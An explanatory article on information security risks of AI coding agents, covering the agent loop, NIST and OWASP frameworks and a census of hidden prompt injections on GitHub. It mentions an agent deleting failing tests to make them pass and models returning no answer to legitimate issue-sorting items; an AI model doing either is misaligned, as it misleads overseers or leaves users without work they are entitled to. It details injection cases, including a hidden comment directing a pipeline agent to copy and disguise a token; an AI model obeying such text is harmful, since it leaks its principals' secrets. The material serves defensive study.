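# Information security risks of AI coding agents

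## What a coding agent is and where it can be attacked

An AI coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands to complete a programming task. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in small steps, sometimes dozens of them. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Most of the security problems specific to coding agents arise because the agent usually has the access rights of the developer or company that runs it, while much of the text it reads comes from strangers.

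Earlier programming assistants gave attackers less to exploit. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) distinguishes three generations. Between 2020 and 2022, tools such as the first GitHub Copilot suggested code inside the file a developer was editing, and an attacker could do little beyond tampering with the training data or manipulating the suggestions. Chat assistants followed, but developers still had to insert the generated code by hand. Since about 2024, agents have read files, browsed the web and run commands themselves.

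Coding agents are now a routine part of software development. On GitHub, Microsoft's widely used site for storing and sharing code, more than 40% of code changes proposed in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Amplifying's index of coding agents (2026) found a visible agent mark on only 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public proposals in its data to December 1. The lower figure does not contradict the higher one, because the sample covers only minutes of GitHub's traffic and misses unmarked agent work.

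### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness that supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness runs that loop. The loop goes as follows, with the permission check made explicit.

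1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive at this step. For Codex this includes the vendor's base instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox (an enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach), any standing instructions from the user's files, the current folder, and finally the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command.
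3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules, asks the user if the rules require it, and carries the call out.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. One request can involve hundreds of calls before that happens.

The division of labor matters for security because the model can only propose actions. A rule enforced by the harness holds whatever the model outputs, while a rule that exists only as text in the context holds only as long as the model follows it. That text can also be lost. When the context approaches the model's size limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. A developer who tells the agent at the start of a long session to stay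 away from the production database may therefore lose that protection later in the session.

Until the harness makes such a summary, though, everything stays in the context. Codex adds each result to the end and leaves the earlier part unchanged, so a sentence from a web page read at the third step is still in the model's input at the fortieth.

### One bug fix, from issue to pull request

Suppose a free software library for handling dates crashes on February 29. Its code is in a public repository, a collection of files and the history of every change to them. A user reports the crash by opening an issue, a discussion thread attached to the repository. One of the maintainers, the people who run the project, starts an agent in a terminal on a laptop and asks it to fix the crash.

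When a session starts, the context already contains text from several authors. The vendor wrote the base instructions, and the maintainer typed the request. If the repository has an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, anyone whose changes the project has ever accepted may have written part of it. The harness loads that file as standing guidance, which Codex gives the same "user" label as the maintainer's request. A hostile edit to the file would therefore influence every session that starts in the same folder.

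**Reading the bug report.** The model proposes a tool call to fetch the bug report. The harness runs it, if necessary with the maintainer's GitHub credential (a password, key or access token that lets its holder use a system). Anyone with a GitHub account could have written the report, so this step crosses a trust boundary, the line between content or code that a system may rely on and content or code that an outsider can control. Reading still looks harmless, and permission rules often allow it without asking for approval.

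The maintainer may not even see what the agent receives. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes inside the raw text of a page, but most agents get the raw text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue filed in July 2026 with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. On screen, it looked like an ordinary report about special characters in access keys. In a hidden comment, the person who filed it instructed the agent that checks the project's issues for duplicates to copy an access token to a place where later output could expose it.

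**Finding the fault.** The agent runs the project's tests, reads the error output, then finds and reads the relevant source files. Past contributors wrote those files, and some of the error messages come from packages, ready-made components that the library depends on and that people outside the project wrote. Both the files and the messages could contain planted instructions for the model. Running the tests also executes the project's code and its packages' code with the maintainer's rights, so a malicious package can do damage even if the model ignores every planted instruction.

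The permission mode determines how much of this the maintainer sees. In Claude Code's manual mode, the maintainer must approve each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in current versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky.

**Writing the fix.** The agent edits the date code and runs the tests again. Anything in the model's context may have influenced the new code. The code may contain a security flaw because the model made a mistake or because the issue steered it toward one, and tests for February 29 will not catch either kind of flaw. The edit is easy to reverse because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

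**Opening the pull request.** A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a repository, with a page where others can review them. The agent submits it with the maintainer's credential. In a public repository, the pull request is visible to everyone as soon as it is opened, so if the agent has copied a password into the code or the description, the password leaks before a reviewer can catch it.

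The pull request also triggers the build pipeline (often called CI/CD), which automatically tests, reviews or publishes code. The pipeline runs on a different machine with its own credentials, which in some projects allow it to release new versions to users. A second agent may review the change there, with the first agent's text in its context. Instructions in the original issue can therefore reach a system that the person who filed the issue cannot log in to.

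Maloyan and Namiot name four trust boundaries that a coding assistant should maintain. The user's instructions should outrank outside content. The agent should treat tool output as data. One tool should not be able to alter how another behaves, and past sessions should not compromise the present one. Ordinary convenience features make all four boundaries harder to maintain. For instance, Claude Code saves notes for itself while working and loads the beginning of those notes into each new session. This is useful to the developer, but it could also carry text planted by an attacker into later sessions.

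### Where agents run and what they can reach

The maintainer in the example used a terminal. The same loop also runs inside code editors, on vendors' servers and in build pipelines, and the possible damage depends on where it runs.

| Where the agent runs | What it can typically reach | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Code editor | The open project and, through commands, the developer's other files, programs and network | The developer |
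| Terminal | Whatever the developer could do from the command line | The developer, or a script |
| Vendor's cloud | A copy of the repository on a remote machine, a token for the repository, and any secrets or network access the customer adds | A developer, for example by assigning it an issue |
| Build pipeline | A shell on the pipeline's machine, often with tokens and other secrets | An event such as a new issue, which in some projects any account can cause |

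Coding agents in editors and terminals are more alike than they look. OpenAI uses one harness for the command-line, cloud and editor versions of Codex, and Anthropic says a terminal agent can run any command the developer could run. Permission rules and sandboxes restrict this access, but sometimes by less than a user might assume. The sandbox Bolin describes covers only Codex's own command tool. It doesn't cover tools that a user adds through a tool server, a separate program that offers the agent extra functions, so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

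An agent in a vendor's cloud has no direct path to the files on a developer's laptop, so much of what an attacker would want is out of its reach. But this separation is getting harder to see. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that a single Copilot cloud session can now move between GitHub's app, an editor, the command line and the web, and that the app can run agent work across several repositories in parallel. The window where a developer watches an agent therefore doesn't reliably show what the agent can access.

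Pipeline agents are the most exposed to strangers. Nakibly and Babo describe agents that sort new issues, review pull requests or run commands inside the pipeline. Many of these agents start on events that any GitHub account can trigger, so an outsider can choose both the text the agent reads and when it runs, and there may be nobody present to refuse a tool call.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

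Security engineers classify harms by the property an attack violates, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on the same terms in its risk categories. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. An agent violates it by pasting the maintainer's cloud password into a public pull request. Integrity means that data and code change only in authorized ways. An agent violates it by adding code to the date library that secretly gives an outsider access. Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them. An agent can violate it by deleting the project's files or by rerunning tests until the month's computing budget is gone.

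Maloyan and Namiot list five aims for an attacker. Stealing data, injecting malicious code and disrupting work match these properties fairly directly. The other two, gaining higher privileges and securing lasting access, are better understood as means to any of those three. Losses can also occur without an attacker, as when an agent deletes files by mistake.

### Instructions and data in one stream

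In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions that make a model act on their behalf. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instructions through the agent's main input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material the agent will read while working, such as an issue, a web page, a code comment or a tool description. Direct injection is a minor worry for an agent on a developer's own laptop, because the person typing already has all the agent's permissions. It becomes serious when an agent takes requests from the public.

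One obstacle to making a model ignore instructions it finds in an issue is that it receives commands and data through the same channel. The software converts the whole context into a single sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model computes its response from all of them. Conventional programs can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can accept a query through one channel and a customer's name through another, and it will not execute the name.

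Codex labels each message in the context with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Vendors also train models to give more weight to higher-ranking sources. But the model receives the labels in the same sequence as everything else, and its tendency to follow them is learned, so an attacker can look for ways around it. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this kind of training reduces attacks without eliminating them.

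The other obstacle is that an agent's job often requires acting on what a document says, which would be true even with perfect labels. A good bug report lists the steps that reproduce the fault. A README, the introductory page of a repository, gives the command that runs the tests. An agent that refused to act on any such sentence could not have fixed the February 29 bug. Nakibly and Babo note that a project that tells its own issue-sorting agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who uses similar wording to tell the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. The difference depends largely on who wrote the words and whose agent they address, and a model cannot reliably determine either from the text.

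### The confused deputy

Suppose the person who reported the date bug wants the maintainer's cloud credentials. The laptop's operating system would deny that person access to the file that holds them, but it allows the agent to open the file because the agent runs under the maintainer's account. If planted text gets the agent to open the file and post its contents in a comment, every access check can pass, because a program under the maintainer's account has opened the maintainer's own file and used a valid token to post a comment on GitHub.

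A program in this position is a confused deputy, meaning that it uses authority granted by one party on behalf of another who lacks that authority. Nakibly and Babo apply the term to issues and pull requests, which anyone can write and the maintainers' agents read. By contrast, maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there normally requires a maintainer who is willing to harm the project's users.

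Ordinary access control does little to stop a confused deputy, because it checks which account is making a request but has no record of who instigated it. It can still limit the damage. If the agent that fixes the date bug holds a token for one repository, cannot open the credentials file and cannot contact unfamiliar network addresses, an attacker who fully controls the model's output can do only what that token allows.

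## How NIST and other frameworks classify the risks

A company that uses coding agents in editors, cloud sessions and build pipelines has to decide which risks to address first and who is responsible for each. Several organizations publish frameworks to help with these decisions. The usual starting point in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework that NIST released in January 2023 and is currently revising.

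### Risk and the four functions

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the framework that contains this definition, gives no formula for combining the two and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept.

The likelihood and impact of an attack both depend on where the agent runs, so the same planted instruction can be a small risk in one place and a large one in another. On a maintainer's laptop, an attack is fairly unlikely to get through because the maintainer chooses which issues the agent reads, but it could expose every credential on the machine. An attempt is much more likely in a build pipeline that starts an agent on each new issue, though a successful attack does little harm if the agent holds only a token for reading public code. A pipeline agent with a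 token that can publish new versions is the case to fix first.

One piece of NIST's advice on priorities fits coding agents badly. NIST suggests that systems designed to interact only with other computers, and trained on non-sensitive data, "may call for lower initial prioritization." A pipeline agent that handles only files and commands could fit this description, but the damage it can do depends mostly on its credentials and the commands it is allowed to run, which these criteria don't cover. NIST does add that organizations should keep reassessing such systems because they can affect people indirectly.

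NIST also warns that a company that deploys a model may face risks the model's developer did not foresee. For instance, the vendor of a coding agent can test how well the model resists planted text, but it cannot know that a customer keeps the production database password in the project folder.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and oversight. A company might decide here who may connect an agent to production systems.
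- Map establishes what a system is for, what it depends on and whom it could harm. The results inform a first decision about whether to use the system at all.
- Measure covers testing before deployment and monitoring afterward, such as trying planted instructions on an agent in a test repository.
- Manage covers the response to each risk, which an organization can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept. It also covers shutting systems down and recovering from incidents.

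Each function has numbered subcategories, such as GOVERN 1.6, which covers keeping an inventory of AI systems. NIST expects most users to begin with MAP once they have some governance in place, but it prescribes no order and cautions that the actions "do not constitute a checklist."

### Information security in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024) applies the framework to models that generate text, code and images. It defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, the ninth of which is Information Security.

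Section 2.9 of the profile describes two main information security risks. Generative AI can make hacking easier by helping people find vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them, or produce malware and phishing messages. It also gives attackers another target, because the model itself is vulnerable to prompt injection and to data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants.

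An attacker can use a coding agent to break into other people's systems, or can turn a developer's own agent against the developer. These risks need different defenses because a company can restrict what its own agent reads and does but cannot control the agents that criminals run. Against those, it has to patch faster and watch its systems more closely.

The profile's short definition of Information Security only partly fits a team that just uses an agent. It includes attacks on a system's availability and on the confidentiality or integrity of training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These mostly concern companies that build models, while a team using a coding agent has more reason to worry about its cloud passwords and customer database. The longer text of section 2.9 is more relevant, because NIST notes there that researchers have already used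 indirect prompt injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely.

Neither risk covers an agent that deletes a database with no attacker involved. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024. In a footnote, it suggests a possible grouping that puts Information Security under misuse by humans.

### What the suggested actions involve for a coding agent

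The profile's tables of suggested actions are more specific. Each action has a code (GV-1.6-001 is the first action under GOVERN 1.6) and is tagged with the risks it addresses. A security team could search the tables for the Information Security tag and work through the results.

GOVERN 1.5 concerns monitoring and periodic review. Its only action with the Information Security tag, GV-1.5-002, calls for reviewing how the organization handled and disclosed past incidents, and then correcting its procedures. Suppose the date library's agent leaked a token after reading a hostile issue. To review how it handled the leak, the team would need session logs showing what entered the context, which tool calls followed, and who or what approved them. The team would also have to judge whether it told the library's users soon enough.

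NIST lists assigning responsibility for incident monitoring as a separate action (GV-1.5-001) from reviewing incidents. It tags this action only with Information Integrity, a category about false and misleading content, so a team that searches by the security tag would miss it.

In GV-1.6-001, under GOVERN 1.6, NIST suggests that organizations list their generative AI systems and adapt the inventory to the systems' risks. A single entry for "Claude Code" would not help much, because the program can have very different access on a laptop than in a pipeline. A useful entry would record where the agent runs, which model and harness version it uses, which tool servers it loads, which credentials it holds and which events start it. NIST's list of details to consider, in GV-1.6-003, includes the underlying model, known issues and human oversight roles, but not tools or credentials. GV-1.6-002 covers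 inventory exemptions for AI embedded in other software. A company that exempted its code editors could lose track of the agents inside them.

MEASURE 2.7, which covers security and resilience, is the part of the profile closest to everyday security engineering. Seven of its nine actions are tagged Information Security.

| Action | NIST's suggestion, in short | What a team with a coding agent could do |
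|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess the likelihood and magnitude of threats such as backdoors, compromised dependencies and data breaches | Trace what an outsider could reach through each agent and rank the paths |
| MS-2.7-002 | Compare security and the tracking of content origins with industry standards | Check whether the repository shows which changes an agent drafted and who approved them |
| MS-2.7-004 | Choose metrics for how well security measures work | Count blocked tool calls and attempts to open forbidden files |
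| MS-2.7-006 | Measure how many recommendations from security checks and incidents the organization carries out | Track how long a known fault, such as an overly broad token, remains |
| MS-2.7-007 | Attack the system in a controlled exercise, including with prompt injection | Plant harmless test instructions in a practice repository, with fake credentials as bait |
| MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning has not weakened the controls | Repeat the tests on any model the team has trained further on its own code |
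| MS-2.7-009 | Verify regularly that security measures still work | Repeat the tests after each change to the model, harness or instruction files |

The exercise in MS-2.7-007 produces an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal in a specified test. NIST does not set an acceptable rate. If an agent follows two of a hundred planted instructions, the team has to decide whether that is tolerable, and the decision should depend on what the agent can reach. Two failures could be acceptable for an agent with no access to secrets or the network, but they would be alarming for one that publishes releases, because an attacker can keep trying.

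MS-2.7-009 is more important than it may seem, because a vendor can replace the model or change the harness's default permissions in a routine update. After such a change, earlier test results apply to a different system from the one in use.

NIST also applies the security tag to actions on threat modeling, incident reports and criteria for deactivating a system. Deactivating a coding agent should include stopping the program and revoking its tokens, in case someone has already copied the tokens. But NIST doesn't apply the security tag to reviewing generated code, which many security teams would rank among their highest priorities. It suggests this review in MS-2.6-004 and tags it with Value Chain and Component Integration and with Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content.

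### Agent risks in NIST's other categories

Three other categories in the profile matter for coding agents. Value Chain and Component Integration covers third-party parts that an organization has not vetted properly or cannot trace. Human-AI Configuration covers how people and AI systems work together, including automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to an automated system. Data Privacy covers leaks and unauthorized use of personal or other sensitive data.

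| NIST's term | Part of a coding agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information Security: prompt injection | The context, especially issues, web pages and tool results | A hidden comment in a bug report instructs the agent to copy a token |
| Information Security: data poisoning | The model, through its training data | Planted examples make the model more likely to write a particular flaw |
| Information Security: easier hacking | The whole agent, in an attacker's hands | A criminal's agent searches the date library for vulnerabilities |
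| Value Chain and Component Integration | The model, harness, tool servers, plugins and packages that others supply | A tool server behaves differently after an update that nobody reviewed |
| Human-AI Configuration | Permission prompts, permission modes and code review | A tired maintainer approves the fortieth command without reading it |
| Data Privacy | Files, databases and logs within the agent's reach | Customer records from a test database appear in a public pull request |

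A single incident can involve risks from most of these rows. For example, a careless supplier's tool server might return text with planted instructions, and a developer might then approve the resulting command, which sends customer records outside the company. NIST acknowledges that some of its risks cut across categories. In a large company, though, the purchasing department may vet the supplier, the privacy office may look after customer data and the security team may test for prompt injection, without anyone examining how one failure could lead to the next.

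### From "AI" to "SI"

NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence," or SI, where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence." An executive order of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence," directs federal departments and agencies to make this change. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, documents from before the order stay unchanged, so NIST AI 600-1 keeps its name.

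NIST's general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that works with AI developers on testing and security, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary federal practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for incidents in training and evaluation, uses the new name.

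The federal term "superintelligence" (SI) does not require a system to be far more capable than people, as researchers' use of the word usually does. The October practices describe an SI agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools. NIST described an AI agent system in almost the same words in January. An agent that fixes date bugs is therefore an SI agent in federal usage. Anyone looking for NIST's guidance now has to search for both "AI agent" and "SI agent".

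### NIST's newer work on agents

The possibility that an agent causes harm without an attacker, which section 2.9 leaves out, appears in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST published this list of questions for developers, users and researchers in January. It distinguishes three sources of risk specific to the models inside agents:

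1. attacks during training or use, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection;
2. models with deliberately placed backdoors;
3. models that nobody has tampered with, but whose behavior still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

One of NIST's examples of the third source is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. A coding agent instructed to make every test pass could delete the tests that fail.

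NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the request covers only half of what section 2.9 describes. Several questions apply directly to coding agents, such as how to reverse unwanted actions and whether some established security practices are unsuitable for agents. The comment period closed on March 9, 2026. The answers will inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

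NIST names types of attacks in a separate series. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2e2025, divides AI into predictive systems, such as those that classify images, and generative ones. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each type of attack has an identifier. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it is listed under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can use planted text to compromise any of the three. Companies that use different internal names for an attack can use the identifier to confirm that they have encountered the same type. But the 2025 edition covers the security of agents in less than a page, and it excludes failures that occur without an adversary.

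*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) updates this taxonomy. NIST published the draft, SP 2400-102e2026, on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and the defenses against them, and adds a separate index of those attacks. It keeps the general scheme of life cycle stages and attacker goals from the 2025 version. Teams can already use the draft to describe incidents more precisely, but some labels may change before the final version.

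*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework's functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, and the profile applies them in three areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI to improve an organization's defenses, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI. A company might limit its pipeline agents' access under Secure, have an agent look for vulnerabilities in its own code under Defend, and prepare under Thwart for criminals who use agents to look for the same vulnerabilities.

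Secure and Thwart correspond roughly to the two risks in section 2.9. Defend adds a use of AI that can conflict with Secure, because an agent that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities needs broad access, which makes it more valuable to hijack.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile by the time comments closed in January 2026, and many concerned agents. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in May, compares three ways to respond. NIST could write a separate section on agents, mention agents throughout, or add points about agents only where they differ most from other AI. NIST preferred the last option, partly to avoid favoring one technology over others. This is reasonable for a general document, but someone responsible only for coding agents would have to pick out the relevant points from tables that filled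 about seventy pages in the preliminary draft.

The control overlays may be the most useful of these projects for engineers. They build on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a large catalog better known as SP 800-53. An overlay selects controls from the catalog and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. The single-agent overlay would cover the maintainer's agent. If a second agent reviewed the first one's pull request, the multi-agent overlay could apply too.

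NIST has made slow progress since publishing the concept paper in August 2025. When it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, it listed a draft outline only for the predictive AI overlay and still described both agent overlays as proposed.

### What OWASP and MITRE add

Two lists from outside the government are already more specific about agents. One is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published in December 2025. Its entries include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, and memory and context poisoning.

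This level of detail helps when a team reviews a design. Under NIST's 2024 profile, the team might record the hostile date-bug issue only as prompt injection. With OWASP's list, it can record three problems, each with its own remedy: the planted text that changed the agent's goal, the tool the agent misused, and the excessive privileges that let the damage spread. OWASP also lists rogue agents, which depart from their intended function.

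MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS includes case studies and groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system, staying there or taking data out. This makes it better suited to tracing an attack from beginning to end. For the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI issue, for example, a team could examine whether a defense might have worked when the comment entered the context, when the agent read the token, or just before the token became visible to outsiders.

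NIST's Govern function addresses who maintains the inventory of agents and who may accept a risk on the company's behalf, while the two lists offer little guidance on either question. A company could sensibly use NIST's framework to assign the work and the lists to plan and test the defenses.

### Whether engineers can act on these categories

An engineer configuring a coding agent could object that the NIST categories are too general to use and that nobody has to follow them. Much of NIST's own material supports this objection. The AI RMF sets no risk tolerance, and the profile recommends testing for prompt injection but sets no passing score. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal standard. Participants in the Cyber AI Profile's January workshop emphasized that they needed resources for implementation as well as for managing risk across a company.

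NIST's defenders can reply that the detail exists elsewhere. SP 800-53 already contains controls such as least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs, and the overlays are supposed to show how such controls apply to agents. NIST also lists measures in its discussion essay that a team could adopt today:

- short-lived credentials and a unique identity for each agent, a subject on which NIST has a separate paper;
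- isolated environments with restricted files, processes and network access;
- logs of prompts, retrieved content, tool calls and approvals;
- a quick way to disable an agent's identity and suspend its tools;
- the ability to roll back changes.

For the date library, these measures could mean a token that is limited to one repository and expires after an hour, a sandbox that can contact only GitHub and the package registry, and logs that are kept after the session ends. An engineer could set up most of this in a day or two.

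The reply is convincing for measures like these, which limit damage whatever the model outputs, but weaker where a control depends on telling good instructions from bad ones. The essay's advice on prompt injection is to treat all external content as untrusted and to check carefully before sensitive actions. A bug-fixing agent has to act on external content, however, so somebody must still decide which actions are sensitive. Such an agent routinely posts comments on GitHub, but a hijacked agent could use a comment to leak a password from inside the sandbox just described. Neither the essay nor the general catalog resolves cases like this. A single-agent overlay might, but NIST has not yet drafted one.

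The guidance is voluntary, but its lack of detail is a bigger problem. US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, so a finished overlay could strongly influence them and their suppliers, and private companies can write NIST's controls into contracts. But how strict a contract requiring "testing for prompt injection" is depends on the test, and for now each company has to choose its own attacks, number of attempts and highest acceptable attack success rate.

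## Instructions hidden in the text an agent reads

A team that has to choose its own test attacks can start with real ones. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text that people don't see on the page but agents receive. They call the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI issue the most elaborate theft attempt they found.

### From an issue to a tool call

The issue is number 28575 in the google-gemini/gemini-cli repository. Five things have to happen for the attack to succeed:

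1. An outsider files the issue. GitHub stores the full text, including the hidden comment.
2. The new issue starts the project's duplicate-checking agent in the build pipeline, and the harness puts the raw text into the context.
3. The model accepts the comment as an instruction. The comment addresses the duplicate-checking agent by its role, announces an invented "maintenance verification mode" and orders the agent to run a command with its shell tool. The attacker used the tool's real name, which appears in the project's workflow files.
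4. The model outputs the tool call. The harness receives a valid request for a tool that the agent may use, so it runs the command, which copies the pipeline's GitHub token into a setting that later steps can read.
5. A later step prints or posts that setting, and the token becomes public. The command disguises the token so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets doesn't catch it, and the setting's name resembles the agent's normal output.

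The model makes its mistake in step 3. Before that, the agent reads new issues as intended, and afterward ordinary software carries out a request that looks legitimate.

An agent fetches web pages and READMEs in the middle of a task, so the attacker can't choose when the text arrives, and the victim is whoever sent the agent there. Nakibly and Babo found one README containing a hidden comment with instructions for any coding agent to carry out a long download, launch and training run "without asking the user for confirmation." In another, the project's lead developer had hidden an instruction to buy a digital token.

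The problem extends beyond hidden comments on GitHub's issue pages. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) describes hidden instructions on another Microsoft development platform that can make an agent use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. In *GitLost*, Levi reports that a single issue in a public repository could make GitHub's Agentic Workflows leak data from the same organization's private repositories.

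### What a census of GitHub found

Researchers had shown many times that such attacks can work, and a framework called GitInject reproduces them in live build pipelines. Nobody had counted how often people try them on GitHub before Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Two thirds came from a complete crawl of the public issues and pull requests created from June through September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, and went back to August 2025.

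The researchers looked for hidden text because a trial search for suspicious phrases had mostly found people discussing prompt injection. Automatic filtering left 4.9 million items that contained hidden text, and two language models used in sequence narrowed these to 13,141. Of those, 60% contained only text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates. Reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items examined.

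| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request that the AI reviewer comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing other people's agents | 345 | An order to leave the human's part of a pull request alone |
| Attacking other people's agents | 43 | The token theft in issue 28575 |

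The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets from the agent's environment. Sixteen tried to make the agent do something for the attacker, and eleven of those were copies of one bait issue that a single account filed in its own repositories. The issue contained instructions for any agent trying to fix it to first follow the account and star all its repositories. A more dangerous example targeted a small Discord game whose owner lets a coding agent build features that players request. One player submitted a request with a hidden instruction to secretly give that player a million points.

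The other eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework repository, an attacker used a fake note to claim that an issue had already passed review and to tell the agent that screens new issues to let it through.

Most of the 43 attacks had a specific target. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project runs, usually one that sorts new issues. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and nine named the agent's real tools or output fields.

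Some of these attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack ran, and several targeted projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo left out 11 probes that were clearly harmless tests but kept these six because such services can also receive real secrets.

Few projects delete the hidden text after an attack. On November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so agents can still read it months later.

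The rate of hidden text directed at AI more than doubled between June and September, mainly because more projects used it to coordinate their own agents. The crawl found 15 attacks in June, 11 of them the bait issues, and between four and eight in each later month. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 legitimate hidden markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check, all in plain text that any commenter could imitate. They saw no attack that copied a real marker, and they did not test whether the agents check who posted one.

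### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models, each with a short prompt telling it to act as the targeted agent. The models could request a shell and three other tools, but the tools were dummies and nothing ran. Each model also received every item without its HTML comments, to show what it would do without the hidden text.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only in part. These included half of the attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, carried out none. With the comments removed, no model performed an injected action. Luna's result matters because small, cheap models are a natural choice for an agent that runs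 on every new issue.

The agents sometimes resisted the attacks but failed to do their job. Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet 5.5 to 16, though a few of these refusals also occurred without the hidden text. An outsider who can't steal anything from such an agent might still be able to stop it from sorting issues.

The zeros also need caution. Each model gave only one response per attack, and a model that follows one planted text in thirty would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of following none of 43. The prompts also only approximated the projects' real ones, and the real prompts might make an agent safer or more vulnerable.

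### What a census of hidden text cannot count

An attacker can leave an instruction visible in the middle of a long error log, where a busy maintainer may not notice it. The census would miss such an instruction. It also leaves out commit messages, source code and instruction files, and it covers only public repositories.

Coverage is uneven even for hidden text. The complete crawl contains no comments, and GH Archive has become a small sample, with only about 2% of the crawl's issues in August 2026. GH Archive also lacks pull request descriptions after early October 2025, so most of those written before the crawl began in June are missing. Manual review could remove the classifiers' false alarms but could not recover attacks they had missed. The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum, and the census doesn't show how many succeeded.

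### When attackers keep trying

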